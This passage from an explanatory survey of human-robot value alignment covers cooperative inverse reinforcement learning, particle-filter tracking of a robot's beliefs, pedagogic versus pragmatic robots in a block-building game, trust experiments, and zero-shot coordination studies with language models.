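The pedagogic cook chooses her actions with the robot's current belief in mind, and in the original CIRL game she can calculate it exactly. Real users can rarely calculate that belief. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose an algorithm for a human who cannot see the robot's belief and has to estimate it from what the robot does.

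### Beliefs about beliefs

The robot's belief $b_R$ is a probability distribution over what the human wants. The human's estimate of that belief is a second distribution, which Li and colleagues write as $b_H(b_R)$. For example, the robot might give soup a probability of 0.3 while the cook thinks it gives soup 0.8. To interpret her actions correctly, the robot needs an estimate of her estimate, which she might also try to guess, and so on without end. In the original game, the belief and the estimates all match because her estimate is exact and the robot knows this.

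The human in this version follows the same exponential rule as the pedagogic cook, but uses her estimate of the robot's belief instead of its actual belief. So if she overestimates how much the robot has learned, she may stop teaching too early.

### Tracking the robot's belief with particles

The human's uncertainty about the robot's belief is a distribution over distributions, which is hard to calculate exactly. Li and colleagues approximate it with a particle filter. This standard method for tracking a hidden quantity keeps a finite set of guesses, called particles. Here each particle is a complete candidate for what the robot believes. The filter has four steps, and repeats the last three in every round:

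1. Sample $N$ candidate beliefs $b^{(1)},\dots,b^{(N)}$ from a prior over what the robot might believe at the start.
2. Move each candidate forward by applying the robot's own update rule to it, using the actions that both players took.
3. Weight each candidate by how well it predicts the robot's next action, $w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\pi^R(a^R \mid s, b^{(i)})$.
4. Resample, by drawing a new set of $N$ candidates in which each old one appears roughly in proportion to its weight.

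For the last step, Li and colleagues lay the weights end to end along a line of length 1 and place $N$ evenly spaced points on it, starting from a random offset. For each point, they copy the candidate whose segment contains it. This gives more even coverage than drawing every candidate independently.

Suppose a cook wants soup and considers four possible values for the probability the robot assigns to her wanting soup. She leaves the spinach alone, and the robot treats this choice as three times as likely if she wants soup as if she wants salad. The robot will purée the tomatoes if its probability for soup is above 0.6. Otherwise it will toast bread, which both dishes need. The cook sees it toast bread.

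| Candidate belief in soup | After the cook's action | Predicted robot action | Copies after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | Toast bread | 2 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | Toast bread | 2 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | Purée tomatoes | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | Purée tomatoes | 0 |

The average of her candidates was 0.61 before the robot moved and is now 0.41. She has learned from the toast that the robot is less convinced than she thought, so she has a reason to send a clearer signal.

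The example also shows a weakness of the filter. The robot always takes the action it considers best, so a candidate either predicts the observed action or drops out. The update rule adds no randomness, so copies of the same candidate stay identical. The variety among the candidates can therefore shrink but not grow, and if the starting sample contains nothing close to the robot's real belief, resampling cannot add it.

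Li and colleagues also give a formula for turning the particles into the single estimate $b_H(b_R)$. It multiplies the old estimate by the average probability of the robot's action under the candidates. As written, this factor is the same for every $\theta$, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, and the estimate doesn't change. Averaging the particles, as in the example, gives a more natural estimate.

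### What the robot still assumes

The filter is part of the human's half of the algorithm. The robot has the corresponding problem, because the correct likelihood of the human's action depends on her estimate of the robot's belief, which the robot cannot see. Li and colleagues substitute the robot's actual belief for her estimate, both when the robot updates its belief and when it chooses an action. They justify this by saying that the two will be equal once the algorithm has converged.

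But most of the learning has to happen before that point. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the cook wants soup, and assumes she knows this. If she wants soup, it expects her to correct it, and to do something neutral, such as slicing bread, only 10% of the time. If she wants salad, it expects her to slice bread 60% of the time. So when she slices bread, the robot lowers its probability of soup to 0.07. But if she wrongly thinks the robot has already understood her, she might slice bread 60% of the time whichever dish she wants. In that case her action is no evidence of which dish she wants, and the probability should have stayed at 0.3.

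The robot is thus the pragmatic robot of Fisac and colleagues, which assumes that the human knows what it believes, and only the human has changed. Li and colleagues do not make the reverse substitution for the human, because they expect that two biased estimates would rarely converge.

### Agreement and accuracy

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on a cooking task and a grid task. In the cooking task, the players chose ingredients for a dish that only the human knew, and received a reward of 1 for each correct dish. In the grid task, they moved around a grid containing landmarks that the human either liked or disliked. The filter used 100 particles, $\beta$ was 1, and each result is the mean of ten runs of 200 steps.

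They compared it with three other methods. Two were versions of the planner by Malik and colleagues, one that assumes a perfectly rational human and one that assumes a noisy human but ignores the human's estimate of the robot's belief. The third was a multi-agent form of IRL that does not model the human explicitly. The new algorithm ended with the highest belief in the right dish, and earned the most reward in the two largest kitchens, one of which had eight recipes with five ingredients and the other ten recipes with six. It also came closest to the human's true preferences on the grid, where the robot's estimates fluctuated more.

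The comparison does not isolate the benefit of tracking beliefs, because the simulated human behaved differently depending on the method. She took the robot's actions into account only when the method supplied a value function for joint actions, and otherwise followed her own values. Malik and colleagues had found that most of CIRL's advantage comes from the human's teaching, so better teaching may explain part of the lead.

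A further experiment varied $\beta$ in the cooking task over 500 steps. The robot started with a uniform belief and the human with a random estimate of it. The belief and the estimate came to agree at about step 80 with $\beta = 10$, step 140 with $\beta = 5$ and step 260 with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.5$ they never settled, because the human's actions were too random for the robot to learn anything from them, and she could learn little about its belief from its confused actions. The main experiments used $\beta = 1$ and stopped at 200 steps, so a human who started with a badly wrong estimate would probably still have been partly wrong at the end.

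Agreement did not guarantee that the robot was right about $\theta$. The two beliefs matched soonest at $\beta = 10$, but the robot's final belief in the correct dish was higher at $\beta = 5$. Li and colleagues infer that a highly rational human is worse at teaching through actions. This fits Chan and colleagues' proof that noisy behaviour can reveal more about a reward than perfect behaviour.

The robot can identify the true value $\hat\theta$ only if the evidence for it keeps growing against every alternative:

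$$\sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi^H(a^H_t \mid \hat\theta)}{\pi^H(a^H_t \mid \theta)} \to \infty \qquad \text{for every } \theta \neq \hat\theta.$$

If a cook only takes actions that suit soup and salad equally, each action adds zero to this sum. She and the robot could agree forever that the robot gives soup a probability of 0.5.

A program played the human in all these experiments. A real cook would not keep track of 100 candidate beliefs, and few would make 80 moves before finding out what the robot believes. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) warns that people may find it too hard to follow an agent's beliefs during an interaction in some settings, and suggests that the agent report what it has understood.

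### Do people teach with a listener in mind?

People seem to consider what an observer will infer. Besides their study with coloured tiles, Ho and colleagues ran a simpler experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal. Others earned a bonus based on how well a partner who did not know the goal performed after seeing their path.

For two of the goals, a person could choose between equally short routes, one of which looked at first like a route to a different goal. People who were teaching took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were not teaching. They also swerved more often on the way to the third goal. The researchers' model of teaching had not predicted these swerves, so a robot that used it as its likelihood could not have explained them well.

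These teachers had to imagine what a stranger would infer, but the stranger never responded. In the pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people cooked with robots that did respond. They rated the CIRL robot higher than the IRL robot for fluency, contribution, trustworthiness, capability and predictability, and nine found it easier to work with.

The researchers told participants which robot expected to be taught, which may have influenced the ratings. Users would normally have to work this out for themselves, and the pilot cannot show whether they can.

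### Can people tell what a robot believes?

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, measured this directly with a game in which a person commands three robot scouts looking for a safe path across a map. The scouts can also save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore or collect resources, but only the person knows how much each of these four goals matters. In each round, every scout proposes a move, and the person accepts or rejects it.

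The scouts start with equal weights for the four goals and interpret feedback at two levels. The literal level assumes that people tend to accept proposals that serve their goals. The second level assumes that people choose the feedback that will bring the scouts' estimate closest to the truth. If $\bar\theta$ is the current estimate, $\theta^*$ the true weights and $\Delta(m)$ the change that feedback $m$ would cause at the literal level, the probability of that feedback is

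$$q(m) \propto \exp\left(-\beta_2\,\lVert \bar\theta + \Delta(m) - \theta^* \rVert^2\right).$$

This formula assumes that the person knows the scouts' current estimate and how they will react. The scouts also need $\theta^*$, which they do not know, so they instead use the estimate that the literal level would produce. Li and colleagues' robot also replaces something it does not know about the human with something it can calculate.

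The scouts keep only an average set of weights, which is enough to choose a plan because the reward is linear in the weights. They adjust that average in small steps towards a better fit instead of updating a full posterior, so the study is evidence about how each side can estimate the other's beliefs, but only indirect evidence about Bayesian CIRL.

The analysis covered 135 students in three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals, another also saw a one-sentence reason for each, and the third saw a fuller account of gains, drawbacks and the scouts' current priorities. Every second proposal, participants used sliders to estimate the scouts' weights on the goals. To compare rankings of the goals, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

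The scouts' ranking came closer to the true one when participants received explanations. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 with proposals alone, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones, although the two groups with explanations did not differ significantly. Participants who saw only proposals were no better at judging the scouts' weights at the end of the game than at the beginning ($p = 0.78$). Both groups with explanations improved, and the group with full explanations judged the weights best.

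This is a problem for the particle filter, which relies on the human learning what the robot believes by watching it act. In this game, people who watched the robot without explanations did not learn its beliefs, even after about 15 rounds of proposals. The map was complicated, though, and a robot's actions might be easier to interpret in a simpler task.

The group with full explanations knew the scouts' weights more accurately than the group with brief ones, but the scouts did not learn significantly more from that group. One possible reason is that each round had only eight combinations of acceptance and rejection, so a rough understanding was enough to choose a good one. Full explanations also made games longer, at 32 minutes on average instead of about 22.

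Because all three groups used the same learning algorithm, the experiment tests the explanations but cannot show whether the second level of interpretation helped. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always eventually reached their destination.

### Robots that correct their teachers

A person's understanding of what a robot believes can become outdated, for instance if someone else teaches the robot. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, call the resulting gap "drift". They distinguish the robot's belief, the teacher's model of that belief, and the robot's model of the teacher's model. The robot uses this last model to decide which misunderstanding to correct.

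In their setting, a teacher shows the robot two arrangements of objects and says which is better. An ideal robot then rules out every reward function that disagrees. Ruling out half of the remaining possibilities delivers one bit of information, and ruling out three quarters delivers two. If $R$ is the region of reward functions that the robot still considers possible, and $R^T$ is the larger region that the teacher thinks it considers, the drift in bits is

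$$D = \log_2 \frac{\text{size of } R^T}{\text{size of } R}.$$

If a second teacher rules out three quarters of the possibilities while the first is away, the drift is two bits. When the first teacher returns, a lesson she thinks is worth two bits may be worth nothing, because the robot may already have learned it. Mirenzi and Admoni prove that a lesson is worth at least what the teacher expects minus the drift.

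The robot can reduce the drift by telling the teacher what it believes. Each statement shows two arrangements with the preferred one marked. A simple statement summarises the robot's average belief. A targeted statement must also be true of the robot's belief, but the robot picks the one that rules out most of the teacher's outdated model of that belief. For example, if the teacher does not know that the robot has learned where the mug goes, the robot shows her the mug in the right place.

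In simulations with four alternating teachers, the number of rounds needed for good alignment grew in proportion to the number of features in the reward. Teachers who always knew the robot's belief needed about 0.8 rounds per feature, while teachers who missed each other's lessons needed about 1.1. Targeted statements reduced the second figure to about 0.95. A robot that chose its own questions needed 1.6 rounds per feature, because a question chosen without knowing the answer gives at most one bit of information on average.

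Mirenzi and Admoni then tested 101 people recruited online, who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person taught under three conditions: no statements, simple statements and targeted statements. In each condition they gave eight lessons, alternating with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they could not see.

The robot ended closer to the true preferences with targeted statements than with none ($d_z = 0.30$, $p = 0.006$) or with simple ones ($d_z = 0.24$, $p = 0.018$). Here $d_z$ is the average within-person difference divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, 0.30 means that the robot ended closer with targeted statements than with none for about 62% of people, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

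The final result also includes lessons from the second teacher, who always knew exactly what the robot believed, so the drop in the robot's regret during people's own turns is a more direct measure of their teaching. On this measure, targeted statements again did better than no statements ($d_z = 0.24$, $p = 0.038$), but their advantage over simple statements was negligible ($d_z = 0.07$, $p = 0.48$). The trial therefore supports telling people what a robot has learned, but gives only weak support for using a model of what they already think to choose the message.

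That model may have been wrong, because the robot assumed that people learned from their own lessons as it did and fully absorbed every statement. The simulations were designed to make this true, but people may forget things or misread a picture of a table. Mirenzi and Admoni cite an earlier study by Callaghan and colleagues, in which statements that allowed for possible biases in the teacher's thinking led to more informative teaching.

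### Learning preferences and earning trust

Other experiments tested whether participants trusted a robot more when it used Bayesian inference to learn what they wanted. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, had 12 engineering students search a simulated town for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, a robot recommended whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. Using the vehicle took extra time, but going without it risked injury. Participants decided for themselves how much weight to give health compared with time, and the robot kept a probability distribution over that weight.

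The robot also estimated how much they trusted it. Its human model says that a person with trust $t$ follows a recommendation with probability

$$P(\text{follow}) = t + (1-t)\,q,$$

where $q$ is the probability that they would have chosen the same action anyway, according to the exponential model. Suppose $q$ is 0.8 for someone who cares mostly about health and 0.2 for someone who cares mostly about time. If trust is 0.9, they follow the recommendation with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.92, so following it says almost nothing about which kind of person they are. Rejecting it has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.08, which makes the second kind four times as likely relative to the first. A robot with trusting users therefore learns about their preferences mainly when they disagree with it.

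Each participant worked with three robots. One used fixed weights and assumed that the person shared them. Another learned the person's weights to predict their behaviour, but still acted on its own weights. The third adopted the weights it learned. Participants gave this adaptive robot the highest trust ratings and followed its advice most often.

Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, repeated the comparison with 54 students and varied the robot's prior. The robot started with a prior based on earlier participants for 30 of the students and a uniform prior for the other 24.

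| Starting prior and measure | Fixed robot | Learns but keeps its own weights | Adaptive robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Informed: recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Informed: team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Uniform: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Uniform: recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
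| Uniform: team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uniform prior, participants trusted the adaptive robot much more than the others and reported less frustration. With the informed prior, trust did not differ significantly, and participants said they were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the fixed one. Bhat, Shi and colleagues suggest that the adaptive robot's small adjustments may have made it seem unpredictable. Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment.

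Much of the adaptive robot's advantage thus seems to come from correcting a bad initial estimate. Most people in this task cared more about health than time, so a robot that began with an accurate estimate of the average preference needed little adjustment. The participants were all students at one university, and a single average would probably fit a more varied group less well.

The benefit may also depend on the level of risk. In the simulations in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a robot with the wrong values lost trust only when the risk was high. A study with people then found that an adaptive robot built and maintained trust better than a non-adaptive one. That study tested only a high-risk scenario, so the low-risk finding comes only from simulated humans.

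## Building blocks: goals that ordinary inference cannot identify

A person can know exactly what a robot believes and still be unable to correct it. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, a human and a robot build a small structure together, and the human can work out the robot's belief at every step. If the robot is literal and starts with a strong enough wrong guess, nothing she does will get her the structure she wants.

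Two blocks are already stacked, and two more will complete the structure. The human places one, then the robot sees where it went and places the other. Each block can go at the side of the stack or on top. Goal A is to have both at the side, and goal B is to have one at the side and one on top, placed in either order. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement and −1 for each wrong one.

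| Human's block, then robot's | Reward if she wants A | Reward if she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

### A ceiling on the literal robot's belief

The literal robot expects the human to place her block as if she were going to finish the job alone. If she wanted A, she would have to start at the side. If she wanted B, she could start in either place, so the robot expects each half the time. Let $b$ be its prior probability for A. After it sees a block at the side, its belief in A is at most

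$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b)\times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

A prior of 0.2 on A therefore rises only to 1/3. The robot still assigns B twice the probability, so it puts the last block on top and completes B. If the human puts her own block on top instead, A is no longer possible, and the robot completes B by adding a block at the side. A human who wants A will get B whatever she does, and the same is true for any prior below 1/3.

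Assuming a more rational human does not help, because the formula already describes a robot that expects no mistakes. If the robot allowed for mistakes, its belief would rise even less, since a person who wanted A might have put her block on top by accident.

The ceiling appears whenever every good action for one goal is also good for another. If A has $k$ best actions and B has $m$, including all of A's, then seeing one of A's best actions multiplies the odds of A by at most $m/k$. The robot learns nothing if the two sets are the same. If B had five equally good first moves, only one of which suited A, seeing that move would raise the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.56, and the robot would build A.

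The result therefore depends on how the designer counts actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat all placements at the side as one action, because the human does not care which way the structure faces. If the robot counted the four sides of the stack separately, A would have four best actions and B five, and the probability of A would rise only from 0.2 to 0.24.

The ceiling applies to a single observation, since here the literal robot has to act after seeing one block. In a longer task it could keep collecting evidence, as the robot in the study did from one book after another.

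### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac overcome the limit by having the robot reason through a short hierarchy of imagined players, each responding to the one before.

1. The *human alone* places blocks as if there were no robot.
2. The *literal robot* interprets her actions on that assumption. It usually takes the action it thinks best, but it sometimes makes mistakes, following the same exponential rule as a noisy human.
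3. The *pedagogic human* predicts how the literal robot will respond to each placement, and chooses the one that leads to the best result.
4. The *pragmatic robot* interprets the human's action as a choice by the pedagogic human, and then takes the best action itself.

Suppose the prior for A is 0.2 and the imagined literal robot has a rationality coefficient of 1. After a block at the side, it thinks B is twice as likely as A, and it puts its own block on top 66% of the time. After a block on top, it is certain of B, and it correctly adds a block at the side 88% of the time. The pedagogic human can therefore expect these rewards:

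| Human's placement | Expected reward if she wants A | Expected reward if she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A person who wants B and works alone has no reason to prefer either placement. Once she takes the robot into account, she should start on top, because a block at the side would leave the robot less sure of what she wants and more likely to make a mistake. Only someone who wants A should start at the side, so the pragmatic robot can interpret a block there as a request for A, even if it began with a strong belief in B.

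The robot approaches certainty only as the human approaches perfect rationality. If the human's own rationality coefficient is 1, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in A from 0.2 to 0.31, which is below the highest belief the literal robot can reach. The belief rises to 0.71 with a coefficient of 5 and to 0.95 with a coefficient of 10. The robot starts to build A when the coefficient is above about 2.7.

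These figures depend on how many mistakes the human expects from the literal robot. If it made none, it would build B after either placement, and she would again have no reason to prefer one. With a coefficient of 10 for the imagined robot, the difference between the two placements shrinks to about 0.0025. A block at the side would then convince the pragmatic robot only if the human's coefficient were above about 545, instead of 2.7. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that, for priors below 1/3, the rationality required of the human grows exponentially as the imagined robot becomes more reliable. The signal also weakens if the imagined robot acts almost at random, because a human who wants B then gains little by making her goal clear.

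Real people probably would not notice such small differences, so the method works best with a moderately unreliable imagined robot. The designer has to choose how unreliable it should be.

### When one round is enough

The hierarchy could continue with a human who responds to the pragmatic robot, a robot that responds to her, and so on. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that it can stop at the pragmatic robot if the game meets two conditions. First, no two goals may share a best action for the pedagogic human. Second, signalling must not reduce the reward available to the team, so that after any of these best actions it can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

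No team can do better than one whose robot already knows the goal. Under the two conditions, a perfectly rational human and the pragmatic robot do as well as that team for every goal, so no other pair of policies can beat them and neither player can gain by changing policy. Because the robot learns the goal in a single step, the result holds however long the task continues afterwards.

The block game meets both conditions, but the office game does not. In the office game, a human with $\theta = 0.49$ had to give up 0.02 to send the right signal, and different values of $\theta$ shared the same best action. Requiring a separate action for each goal is a severe restriction in general, because ten possible actions can identify at most ten goals this way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for later work games in which one action suits several goals and only partly narrows down the possibilities.

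Their algorithm checks the conditions and reports failure if the game does not meet them. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. The block game has eight such combinations, and a game with ten of each would have 1,000. The algorithm also needs the value of each pair of actions for each goal, which it can calculate by ordinary planning with a known goal. It does not have to plan over beliefs, which is the computationally demanding part of Malik and colleagues' method.

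It avoids this by assuming that the robot's uncertainty will disappear after the current step. In most POMDPs that assumption is too optimistic, since a robot that expects to learn the truth anyway has no reason to look for it. The assumption is correct in these games because the robot learns what it needs to know from the human's action.

### If the human is not teaching

The pragmatic robot's inference is sound only if the human takes the robot into account. Suppose she places her block as if she were alone. If she wants B, she starts at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot then infers that she wants A and adds another block at the side, so both players get 0 instead of 2.

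The following table gives the average reward for each pairing when the human is perfectly rational and the robots always take the action they estimate to be best.

| | Literal robot, prior 0.2 | Pragmatic robot, prior 0.2 | Literal robot, prior 0.3 | Pragmatic robot, prior 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human who does not teach | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Human who teaches | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

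Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairings have the same order in every game with a shared reward. If $U$ is the reward for a human and a robot, then

$$U(\text{teaches}, \text{pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{teaches}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{does not}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{does not}, \text{pragmatic}).$$

Each inequality follows from a definition. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a human who teaches. A human counts as teaching only if she does at least as well with the literal robot as a human who does not teach. The literal robot is the best response to a human who does not teach. The proof does not require the human to teach as well as possible, so it allows for many kinds of human error.

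The literal robot therefore has the better worst case, and Milli and Dragan conclude that it may be the safer choice when a designer does not know how people will behave. But the theorem does not give the size of the loss from choosing the wrong robot. With a prior of 0.2, that loss is 0.4 for either kind of human. With a prior of 0.3, the literal robot loses 0.6 with a human who teaches, while the pragmatic robot loses only 0.1 with one who does not.

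A designer who cares about the average therefore needs to know what fraction of people teach. In the block game with a prior of 0.2, the pragmatic robot earns more on average than the other robot if over half of people teach. With a prior of 0.3, over a seventh is enough, and with a prior of 0.01, about 98% would have to teach. When the prior is above 1/3, the two robots behave identically.

### What the human data add

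Milli and Dragan's experiment is stronger evidence against the pragmatic robot than their theorem is. On Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile demonstrations, the pragmatic robot did no better than the literal one, even with people who were trying to teach. With people who were only doing the task, it did significantly worse than the literal robot did with the teachers.

The pragmatic robot did badly even though its human model fitted these people fairly well. Ho and colleagues had found that a model of teaching described the teachers' behaviour better than a model of someone doing the task, even when the second model's level of randomness could be adjusted to fit. Milli and Dragan then tried a more accurate mixture, in which a person chooses at each step between teaching and doing the task. In the best fit, people taught half the time. But giving the pragmatic robot this mixture did not improve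 its guesses about the reward.

They explain that a model can predict actions well and still infer goals poorly. Suppose only people who want salad ever touch the spinach. A model could be badly wrong about whether they chop it or tear it without misjudging anyone's goal, because either action shows that the person wants salad. Another model might get this right but be slightly wrong about slicing bread, which suits both salad and soup. The second model would infer goals less accurately even though it predicted more actions correctly.

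Milli and Dragan prove the point with nine hypothetical observations of people who each have one of two goals. The model that predicts the actions better gives the true goals a joint probability of 1/8, while the worse one gives them about 0.15. However, the better model matches the behaviour exactly, and it gives the true goals a lower probability only because the prior is wrong. The robot assumes that the goals are equally common, although one appears twice as often as the other, and the worse model's error happens to compensate for this. The example does not show that a correct human model could mislead a robot whose prior is also correct.

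The data are also limited because the teachers never saw a response, so they could not find out that a robot was misreading them. The robots only had to identify the reward function, not help anyone. In the cooking simulations by Malik and colleagues, where both players acted, expecting a noisy teacher helped the robot much more when the human was one than it hurt when the human was noisy but did not teach. But the humans in those simulations were programs that, unlike Milli and Dragan's participants, taught in the way the robot expected.

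### Which robot is easier to steer

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot has an advantage even if its model of humans is wrong, because it responds more strongly to what people do. In the block game, a person can get the pragmatic robot to build A by starting at the side, or B by starting on top, whatever its prior. The literal robot with a prior below 1/3 always builds B. They therefore call the pragmatic robot corrigible, meaning that a person can redirect its help, though not necessarily switch it off.

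This reply changes the question from how well people do on average to what they can achieve, so the answer no longer depends on whether they are currently teaching. Someone who wants B and starts at the side will get the wrong structure from a pragmatic robot, but she can start on top next time. Someone who wants A can't learn from her failure with the literal robot, because no other action would have worked.

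The argument assumes that people will interact with the robot again and will learn how it interprets them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only by calculation on the block game, so they have no evidence that people learn this. A robot that responds strongly to signals will also respond strongly to accidents, as the pragmatic robot did when it puréed a distracted cook's tomatoes. The proof that a person can obtain every goal covers only games that meet the two conditions.

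The two papers are therefore compatible. Milli and Dragan give a good reason not to assume that people teach as a particular model predicts, especially when they have only one chance to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that interpreting people literally can make some goals impossible to identify. Their case is strongest where the same person will use the robot repeatedly and can easily correct misunderstandings.

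Milli and Dragan also suggest leaving the robot simple and helping the human to teach it. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, tested something similar with 20 beginners who demonstrated tasks to a robot arm. Ten practised with a headset that showed them what path to follow, how to hold the object and how fast to move. The other ten gave the same number of practice demonstrations without this guidance. Everyone then gave new demonstrations without help, and the researchers trained a separate robot policy on each person's data.

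Policies trained on the guided group's demonstrations succeeded more often, by 63 percentage points on average with simple blocks and by 55 on a longer task. Two months later, with no further practice, the guided group still led by 24 points on a task with an obstacle and by 39 points with unfamiliar fruit. All the demonstrations had completed the task, so the guided group's advantage came from giving demonstrations that were easier to learn from.

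This is good evidence that people can learn to teach a particular machine and remember how. But the robot copied movements and did not infer a reward function. It benefited from consistency in the path, grip and timing, which experts had worked out beforehand. Learning to signal a goal to a robot that keeps a belief about that goal may be a different skill.

### Two buttons with no fixed meaning

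The rewards for the four pairings also show why it is hard to improve one player at a time. With a prior of 0.2, the human and the literal robot earn 1.6. Their reward stays at 1.6 if only the human starts to teach, and falls to 1.2 if only the robot becomes pragmatic. It reaches 2 only if both change.

In the block game, at least, it is clear what to change to. A block on top makes A impossible, so no sensible code could use it as a request for A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also start their hierarchy from how people act alone, which they regard as a focal point, a solution that stands out enough for people to choose it without discussion.

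Some signals have no such starting point. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* describes a human who can press a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for blue seems natural, but pressing blue for red would work equally well if both players expected it, unlike the reversed code in the office game. If the players expect different codes, the robot chooses the wrong object every time.

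The colours at least suggest an answer. Without them, two strangers who each picked a code at random would agree only half the time. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) recommends avoiding such choices when partners have never met. In its example, two players are rewarded if they pull the same lever. Nine of the ten levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9. Strangers who choose at random among the nine would match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They should both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the others.

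The same principle applies when an ambiguous signal is free and a clear one lowers the payoff. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) has large language models play a game of this kind. One player sees either a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off for free. The other sees only the light and has to guess the animal. Both gain 10 if the guess is right and lose 10 if it is wrong. The first player can instead give up 5 to remove a wall between them, so that the second sees the animal.

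Two partners with the same code would earn 10. Strangers whose codes agree half the time would earn 0 on average, so they should remove the wall and earn 5. Hayler and colleagues told the models to aim for a high score with independently developed partners, but many of the models still used the light. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean a cat, after noting that neither meaning was inherently preferable. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog and called this the natural convention.

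Gemini 3 Pro coordinated well with copies of itself because it always used the same code. Other models could not rely on a shared code. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of games, but in only 5% when told that its partner was an identical copy. In the rest of those games, it switched the light on for both animals, which gave its partner no information. More capable models were not reliably better at the game. Two small models nearly always removed the wall, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

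The models did much better when they shared a short text of general principles for coordination, consistently choosing the safe option and earning 5. The text did not define the light's meaning, so it helped only by leading the models to avoid the ambiguous signal. A household robot could do the same by asking its user which object they want, if asking is less trouble than a mistake.

### Learning a convention over many rounds

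Partners who meet repeatedly can do better than just avoiding the problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a human and an assistant who repeat a short game for $T$ rounds. In each round, the human learns her current preference and acts, and the assistant sees her action and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1.

Unlike in CIRL, the preference may change every round and the assistant sees the reward. If the human always presses blue to ask for the red object, the assistant may fetch the blue one at first, but it will get no reward and can try the red one next time. A CIRL robot that assumed the wrong code could keep making the same mistake.

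In their solution, the human keeps a plan for both players. She bases it only on her past preferences, follows her own half and rarely changes it. The assistant does not know the plan, so it runs a separate trial-and-error learner for each human action to find which response earns the most reward. Whenever the human changes her plan, the assistant must relearn some responses, so the method depends on her plan staying mostly stable and on the assistant adapting when it changes.

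In the guarantee from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, assistance regret is the shortfall from $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over all $T$ rounds. They prove that this regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, ignoring factors that are logarithmic or depend on the number of actions. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly, since halving its bound takes about 16 times as many rounds.

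The players can learn faster if they agree on a way to announce changes. Before the first round, they draw a random sequence of human actions to use as an alarm. When the human changes her plan, she plays this sequence and then spells out the assistant's new policy in a shared code. The sequence is long enough that the chance of her playing it by accident is at most $1/T$. The regret then grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so playing four times as many rounds roughly halves the average regret per round.

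No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ by more than logarithmic factors. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do not know whether players could achieve $\sqrt{T}$ without the shared code. Their faster method therefore assumes that the players already have one convention and use it to establish others.

The 63% limit comes from the problem of planning a single round, so it would apply even if one planner controlled both players. No efficient learning algorithm can beat it in every game while keeping regret manageable as the game grows, unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, fast randomised algorithms would exist for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe are hard. The limit concerns the worst case in large games. With two buttons and two objects, a planner can check every code and find a perfect one.

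The guarantees also require that the human's preferences do not depend on the players' past actions. If an adversary could choose each preference after studying the history, regret could grow linearly in $T$. For example, suppose there are three possible preferences but only two signals. Because the players choose independently in each round, the adversary can always find a preference that they will communicate successfully at most half the time. In hindsight, some fixed code would have worked in at least two thirds of the rounds, so the players' average regret is at least 1/6 per round. People's preferences are rarely adversarial, but an assistant's past behaviour can influence them, and the guarantees do not cover that case.

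They do not cover ordinary users either, since few people would maintain a plan for both players and revise it with an optimisation algorithm. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also leave open the case CIRL describes, a long interaction in which the human's preference stays the same.

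## The off switch: when uncertainty makes a robot defer

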